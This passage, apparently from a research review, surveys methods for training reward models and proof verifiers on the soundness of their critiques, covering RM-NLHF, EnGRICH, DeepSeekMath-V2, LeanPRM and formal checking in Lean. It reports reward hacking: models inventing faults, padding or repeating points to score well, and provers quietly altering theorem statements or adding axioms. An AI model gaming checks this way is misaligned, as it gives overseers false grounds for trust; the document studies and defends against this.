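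The team then had DeepSeek-R1 label the flaws in each reason. After training on verdicts alone, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Uncheckable claims and remarks about style also became more common. One would expect this if specific evidence takes effort to find and adds little to the reward.

The evidence in *R-Align* is more mixed. In its experiments, training on verdicts alone did little to improve the reasons behind them, but didn't always make them worse. This training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that came with unsound critiques also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. That share rose by nearly nine points on each of the other two benchmarks. With Qwen3-8B, it fell by about one point on HelpSteer3 and rose by one or two on the others.

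### From unsound critiques to worse policies

A policy usually receives only the reward model's verdict, so the rewards could be useful even if the explanations are untrustworthy. Lai and colleagues tested this by training copies of Qwen3-8B with different reward models. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had nearly the same accuracy on all three benchmarks, but RRM-32B produced many more unsound critiques. Rewards rose steadily with both models, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

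Across the team's reward models, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the policies' average score on eight tests. The correlation was 0.95 for a stricter measure, the share of all comparisons with both a right verdict and a sound critique.

Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. Among the other six reward models, the correlations work out to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. Those six are also closely related, since they are two Qwen models, each in one untrained and two trained versions. The collapse with RRM-32B is still a warning that reward models with similar accuracy can be very different. But RRM-32B differs from Qwen3-14B in size and training as well as in its critiques, so the comparison can't show that unsound reasons caused the collapse.

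A more controlled comparison varies only the reward used to train the reward model. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, policies averaged 57.6% when it was trained on verdicts alone and 59.7% when it was trained on reasons too. With 14 billion parameters, the averages were 59.4% and 61.7%. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on verdicts alone did slightly worse than the same model with no reward training, which gave 58.1%. But on IFBench, which measures how well a policy follows instructions, the score with the smaller reward model fell from 30.3% to 26.9% when reasons were rewarded too.

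### Rewards for overlap with human critiques

The remedy in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, called RM-NLHF, adds a bonus for agreeing with the human critique. If $\hat{l}$ is the reward model's verdict and $l$ the preference label, the reward for a correctly formatted critique is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{l} \ne l,\\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if } \hat{l} = l,\end{cases}$$

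where $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the core arguments of the two critiques overlap with an F1 above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. In the earlier group of eight critiques, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 gives the four sound ones a reward of 1.5, the two lucky ones 1 and the two wrong ones 0. The mean is exactly 1, so the lucky critiques now have an advantage of zero.

A critique with the wrong verdict gets no bonus, no matter how much it overlaps with the human critique. Without this rule, the overlap stopped improving in later training and sometimes declined. Wang, Liu and colleagues found a related problem. When they rewarded only the reasons, their model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

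The F1 threshold discourages padding, but it can also penalize thorough critiques. If the human critique makes one core argument and the model makes that argument and one other, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67, so the model gets the bonus. If the model adds two other arguments instead, F1 is exactly 0.5 and it gets no bonus, even if both are true and the annotator just didn't mention them.

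Measuring recall alone would avoid this, but when the team tried it, the reward model learned to write too many points. With F1, it eventually learned to repeat the same point many times, and the team had to tell the auditor to check for repetition. Wang, Liu and colleagues address padding with average precision, which gives more credit when the matching reasons come early in the list. If a model's first and third reasons match two of four human points, it scores (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If its third and fourth reasons match, it scores (1/3 + 2/4)/4 = 0.21. They multiply this score by 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess with no matching reasons scores 0. Similarly, Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 only when the verdict is right and the auditor approves the critique.

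RM-NLHF had human critiques for only about 36,000 of its 164,000 training pairs. For the rest, it trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward a critique would have received if a human critique had been available. When a critique's verdict is right, a predicted reward of 1.3 is left unchanged and a prediction of 0.8 is raised to 1. A critique with the wrong verdict gets 0 regardless of the prediction.

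MetaRM is updated throughout reinforcement learning because the critiques it scores keep changing, and a frozen copy became steadily less accurate. In a smaller experiment, only half the pairs had human critiques. Awarding the bonus only for those pairs gave worse results than never awarding it. When an updated MetaRM scored the critiques for the other half, results were about as good as with human critiques for every pair.

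### EnGRICH and its keypoints

MetaRM reduces a human critique to a number, which says nothing about what a better critique would contain. *EnGRICH*, from October 2026, keeps more of the detail. One model, the rubric generator, reads the two responses and writes up to five keypoints that a good critique should cover. A second model marks each keypoint as matched, missing or incorrect, depending on how the critique treats it. If the numbers of each are $m$, $u$ and $e$, then

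$$P = \frac{m}{m+e}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{m+u+e}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

For the two responses about the failed presentation, one keypoint might be that the second response sounds clinical. Suppose a critique covers three of five keypoints correctly, omits one, and gets this one wrong by calling the second response warm. Then $P$ = 3/4, $R$ = 3/5 and $F_1$ = 6/(6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. The reward for a right verdict is 1 plus half of $F_1$, or 1.33 here. If the critique had left out the tone of the second response instead of misdescribing it, $F_1$ would be 6/8 = 0.75, so a misstatement lowers the reward more than an omission does.

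The precision in this formula covers only the keypoints in the rubric, so a critique that matches all five and then invents three more faults still scores 1. CriticGPT's invented bugs were this kind of error. RM-NLHF has the opposite weakness, since its F1 penalizes every extra core argument, whether true or invented.

The rubric generator first learns from 12,000 pairs with human critiques. During reinforcement learning, it also trains on 48,000 pairs that have only preference labels. On these pairs, its reward increases when critiques with right verdicts score higher on its keypoints than critiques with wrong ones.

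Other researchers are trying to supervise reasons without a reference critique for every pair. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) sample several judgements and train the model to prefer the better-justified ones among those with the correct verdict. *RightDiff* (2026) has the reward model list the differences between two responses, derive criteria from them and apply each criterion before deciding. The model is also rewarded for finding the right differences.

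### Gains over outcome-only training

The next table compares verdict accuracy after training on verdicts alone with verdict accuracy after training on both verdicts and reasons. Each figure is an average over the benchmarks its paper used, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

| Source | Model | Verdicts alone | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 61.6% | 63.4% |
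| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| *EnGRICH* | Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| *EnGRICH* | Gemma3-12B | 67.4% | 70.3% |

Every row shows a gain, but some are small. The RM-NLHF paper reports an average of 64.8% for its model, which would be a gain of 3.2 points, but the seven scores in that row average 63.4%, a gain of 1.9. The largest gains, in the rationale-consistency study, come mainly from JudgeBench, a test of hard knowledge and reasoning questions, where accuracy rose by 9.1 points with the smaller model and 6.3 with the larger one.

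The reasons usually improved more than the verdicts. On HelpSteer3, *R-Align* raised the 14-billion-parameter model's share of right verdicts with sound critiques from 40.1% to 54.0%, while the model's accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. This comparison favours *R-Align*'s method, which trained the model to satisfy an auditor similar to the one used in the evaluation, with similar reference reasons.

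Independent tests have been less encouraging. *EnGRICH* trained RM-NLHF and the rationale-consistency reward as baselines on the same base models. RM-NLHF gained 0.3 points over outcome-only training with Qwen3-4B and lost 0.2 with Gemma3-12B. The rationale-consistency reward scored 0.1 and 0.8 points below outcome-only training, respectively, but it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs because it needs reasons given by humans. The new training runs also updated only small adapters instead of the whole network, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines.

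The results for policies follow the same pattern. In the RM-NLHF paper, judges preferred the policy trained with its reward model in 52% of comparisons and the policy trained with a verdict-only reward model in 39%. In the *EnGRICH* experiments, policies trained with these two kinds of reward model scored within 0.6 points of each other on three tests, while the policy trained with *EnGRICH* beat the verdict-only one by 2.2 to 3.3 points. Both experiments ran for only 100 updates, which may be too few for a policy to find faults that the rubric misses.

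The *EnGRICH* team also removed parts of the method in turn. Averaging the seven benchmarks for Gemma3-12B gives the following scores.

| Version | Average accuracy | Unsound critiques among correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No guided revision when every verdict is wrong | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| No reward for keypoints | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| Keypoints only for pairs with human critiques | 67.4% | 22.1% |
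| Rubric generator frozen after learning from human critiques | 66.7% | 23.0% |

Outcome-only training reached 67.4%, so the version with a frozen rubric generator did slightly worse than training without critiques. Human critiques taught the generator what a keypoint looks like, but they didn't improve the verdicts until the generator had trained further, mostly on pairs that had only preference labels.

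## Proofs: verification with no final answer to match

A problem that asks for a proof states the conclusion, so a flawed attempt can still reach it. One problem in the dataset from *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) is to show that for every exponent *k* ≥ 2 and every bound *N*, some number larger than *N* divides the sum of the *k*-th powers of its own divisors. A model proposed the number 1, whose only divisor is itself, so the sum is 1 and 1 divides it. But 1 is larger than *N* only when *N* is 0, so the proof fails at the fourth of its five steps.

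In mathematics, most training signals that are easy to collect, including answer matching, voting and Monte Carlo labels, need a final answer to compare. A verifier can also judge an ordinary solution by solving the problem itself and comparing results, without checking the steps. None of these methods work for a proof, so the label has to come from a person, a model that reads the argument, or a program that checks a formal version of it.

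### Frontier-level solutions, marked by experts

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the problems had no short answer to match. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. A step failed if it was wrong, lacked a necessary justification or relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps passed, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that only 37 solutions passed at every step.

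The table gives F1 scores, calculated as on ProcessBench, for some of the 29 verifiers tested.

| Verifier | Output | Finding the first error | Judging every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Long reasoning, then verdicts | 69.7 | 85.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Long reasoning, then verdicts | 60.6 | 74.6 |
| Qwen team's scoring verifier, 72 billion parameters | Scores only | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen team's scoring verifier, 7 billion | Scores only | 32.5 | 42.4 |
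| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Text | 16.4 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Text | 2.5 | 18.4 |

The larger scoring verifier had reached 78.3 on ProcessBench. The reasoning models beat it easily here, but it did better than ordinary chat models of similar size that could also write before judging. Writing a critique seems to help with proofs mainly when the model has learned to reason at length. (The scoring verifiers had training for this job and the chat models only a prompt, which favours the scoring verifiers.)

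Pandit and colleagues describe the scoring verifiers as far below random guessing, which they set at 50. That baseline is too high for finding the first error, because the solutions have about nine steps each and a random guess would pick the right step about a tenth of the time.

Weak verifiers failed by accepting almost every step. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its F1 on steps from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought no real improvement.

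The team also asked whether verifying is easier than solving. Each of the three models judged its own solutions, and it usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly. A verifier that accepts every step judges only the correct steps correctly, so its two shares are equal. A higher share of correct judgements therefore means only that the model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

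Getting better at solving problems doesn't necessarily make a model better at verifying proofs. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to solve problems, its accuracy on such problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but the share of proofs in which it marked every step correctly barely changed, from 48.2% to 48.3%.

By October 2026, Hard2Verify could no longer separate the strongest models well. In tests by the same team, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85.5% at judging whole solutions. This score is the average of a model's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. GPT-5 had scored 89.7% a year earlier with a different prompt. There are 37 sound solutions, so the judgment on a single one changes the score by 1.4 points.

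Newer benchmarks also check a verifier's reasons for its verdict. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs of problems from undergraduate courses and doctoral exams. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% with a critique that matched the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a critique that was unsound, or at least cited different faults from the ones the experts considered important. Across 11 models, F1 fell by an average of 9.0 points when the critique was scored as well as the verdict. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best model at writing undergraduate proofs, yet it rejected only 37.9% of the flawed proofs even when only the verdict was scored.

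### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading the critique as well as the proof

In November 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, described a system that trains a verifier on its reasons and then uses it to train a policy. The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives a grade: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Mathematicians graded a sample of model-written proofs to provide the labels. If the expert's grade is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the score reward is

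$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

With this reward alone, a verifier can earn full marks on a flawed proof by inventing a fault and giving the right grade. So the experts also graded a set of critiques on whether the listed faults were real and justified the grade. The team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same, and multiplied its grade into the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

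Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips an easy case. A critique that misses the gap, reports a nonexistent algebra mistake and gives 0.5 would have earned 1 before the meta-verifier was added. It now earns 0 if the meta-verifier flags the false report. A critique that finds the missing case but grades the proof 0 can earn up to 0.5. RM-NLHF gives no reward for a wrong verdict, even with a sound reason, and still rewards a correct verdict with a bad reason.

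The second check raised the average quality of critiques on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier both measured that quality and supplied the reward, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier scores highly. A policy that receives only the grade would gain little from better critiques, but the team also used the critiques in two other ways, where their soundness matters more.

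The verifier and meta-verifier together label new proofs. The verifier writes many critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier checks every critique that reports a fault. If enough of the critiques with the lowest grade hold up, the proof gets that grade. If no reported fault holds up, it gets a 1. The remaining proofs are sent to human experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.

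They also taught the policy to criticise its own work. After each proof $Y$, the policy writes a critique $Z$ with its own grade $s'$, and its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(0.76\,s + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\,R_{\text{meta}}(Z)\big),$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's grade for the proof. A perfect proof with an accurate critique earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the policy correctly identifies the flaws and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect. Admitting failure therefore pays, but less than even a proof with minor gaps, which earns at least 0.38.

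For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 in total before any revision. It then rewrote the best proofs with critiques in the prompt, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of six problems from IMO 2025 and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on a fifth problem. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90.

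A policy trained with a fallible critic can thus reach gold-medal level without reference answers or formal proofs. The critiques' contribution is less clear, because Shao and colleagues don't report results for a policy trained with a verifier that only gives grades, or with one that never had the second check.

Yes-or-no labels can also improve a proof verifier. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a critique and rewarded them only for the right verdict. Their 32-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. However, the reward also reinforced critiques that looped or broke off but still ended in the right verdict. Training often collapsed within about ten updates of the first such critiques. The team used a language model to withhold the reward from garbled critiques, but that model didn't check the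 mathematics, so this is much weaker supervision than DeepSeek's.

### Checking a named fault

Meta-verification relies on the idea that checking a named fault is easier than finding one. Nie, Ye and colleagues used the same idea to build a verifier called OSVerify in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). One model looks for possible errors in the whole proof and then in smaller and smaller pieces of it. A second model decides whether each proposed error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if the second model judges any error to be serious.

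They tested it with gpt-oss-120B, a fairly weak model by late-2026 standards, to simulate the case where problems are too hard for the verifier to solve. The table gives the share of flawed proofs each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the sound ones. First Proof is a set of questions from mathematicians' own research.

| Method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
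| Vote over 16 judgements of the whole proof | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained second model | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Each set has only 35 to 50 sound proofs, so the 5% limit allows one or two mistakes. The team also chose the thresholds using the test proofs. The gains over voting are still large, and OSVerify also did better than voting when both used the same number of tokens.

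The training in the last row used yes-or-no labels, but each label applied to a proposed error, so a "no" concerned one specific claim rather than a whole proof. Critiques may be useful largely because they turn a vague question into one that can be answered well with a yes or no.

With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. Each presented a claimed solution to a central problem in its field. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main results still held after correction.

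Rewriting the proof can also narrow the question a verifier has to answer. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) has a model restate a proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language, and check each block separately. On Hard2Verify, this method found about 90% of the wrong steps, no more than a plain judge did, but raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with 109 known errors, it also found more of the errors.

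### LeanPRM: step labels from a formal checker

All the labels so far depend on a person's or a model's judgement. Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used it to label proofs written in ordinary language. A Claude model writes each step twice, as a sentence and as a line of Lean, without seeing any output from the checker. The steps before the first line that Lean rejects count as correct, and the rejected step and all later ones count as incorrect. In the proof that proposed the number 1, steps 4 and 5 get a 0.

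Lean can reject a line even when the mathematics is right. One proof correctly used the fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$, but Lean rejected the way the model had called the corresponding library theorem. A second model therefore reads Lean's error message and either repairs a syntax mistake or assigns one of ten error types. Six are mathematical, such as a missing case or an unjustified assumption, and four concern the formal code. The team discarded every proof whose first failure was a formal-code error. This left 10,634 proofs with 152,005 step labels, produced without human annotation.

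Claude Opus 5 audited a sample of the labels by judging the work without seeing how it had been labelled. It disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct. But in each of the two most common mathematical error types, it considered 13 of 30 rejected steps sound. These rates are rough because the audit relies on a single model. Still, Lean's acceptance appears to be much stronger evidence that the ordinary-language proof is right than its rejection is that the proof is wrong.

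The team then trained Qwen3-4B to judge proofs using only the ordinary text, and trained a second copy the same way on PRM800K's human labels. Each row uses that benchmark's own measure of accuracy.

| Benchmark | Untrained | PRM800K labels | Lean labels | Claude Fable 5.1, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (held-out proofs) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
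| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.7 |

Training on Lean labels worked better than training on PRM800K on everything except ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. The team didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so the advantage may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean. The advantage was also smaller on the practical task of picking one of 16 human-graded olympiad proofs. The verifier trained on Lean labels picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the one trained on PRM800K and 32.4% for random choice.

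LeanPRM uses error types, which are more detailed than a binary label but less detailed than a critique, only to filter the data. This made the binary labels cleaner, much as a model judge did for the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels. The verifier's reward still depends only on whether it marks each step, and the proof as a whole, as correct or incorrect, so LeanPRM doesn't test whether error types teach a verifier more than yes-or-no labels do. A fair test would reward a second copy of the verifier for naming the error type as well. Six equally common types would add at most 2.6 bits per error, and the real figure would be lower because unjustified assumptions are so common.

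### When a trusted yes or no is worth more

Formal checking has become central to AI mathematics in 2026. In August OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with Lean certificates. In November, L. Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Liu, the proof was released as a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. No human referee could check an argument of that length step by step.

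Liu also describes what can happen without such a check. In October OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, about half of them unverified. Within days, three were withdrawn because of a sign error, and fourteen more needed revision.

The advantage of a trusted verdict is greatest when sound proofs are rare. If a share $p$ of the proofs is sound, and the verifier accepts a share $t$ of the sound ones and $f$ of the flawed ones, the share of accepted proofs that are sound is

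$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}.$$

On AdvancedMathBench, GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of sound proofs and 26.7% of flawed ones. At those rates, 75% of the proofs it accepts are sound if half of the proofs it judges are sound, but the share falls to 25% if one in ten is sound and 3% if one in a hundred is. The benchmark's proofs were chosen to be hard to judge, so the rates would probably be better on ordinary ones. A formal checker accepts practically no flawed proofs, so the share of its accepted proofs that are sound stays near 100% however rare sound proofs are. The difference between a formal checker and a language-model verifier grows when a policy trains against the language-model verifier and learns to exploit its mistakes.

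This guarantee covers only the formal statement. *QED* (2026) describes models that quietly changed a quantifier, added an assumption or proved a special case, producing a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Some of these changes are easy to block. *RAIN* (2026), which uses the proof checker Rocq, compares the theorem before and after the model's work and rejects attempts that bypass the intended proof, for example by adding axioms.

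Checking that the formal statement captures what mathematicians meant is harder. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with an external force had a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines, but critics still disputed whether its formal statement matched the informal one. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system that tests each statement's meaning, tries it on numbers and checks that it isn't vacuous before anyone attempts a proof. The system sends the cases it can't fix to people. Judgement is still needed, but only for the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

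A critique is more useful when formal checking isn't available or when the attempt has failed. Barkallah and colleagues noted in May 2026 that formal libraries lacked much of modern mathematics and that formalising a research result could take experts months or years, even with AI. When all of a policy's attempts fail, the final verdict gives it no training signal, but a critique can propose a repair. Lean can identify the line that failed, though the LeanPRM audit suggests that the mathematics on that line may be correct.

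Both approaches had worked at olympiad level by the end of 2025. Seed-Prover, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, and DeepSeekMath-V2 solved the same number in ordinary language. The two approaches can also work together, with critiques guiding the search and a formal checker verifying the proofs. A mistaken critique then wastes an attempt but can't get a false proof accepted.
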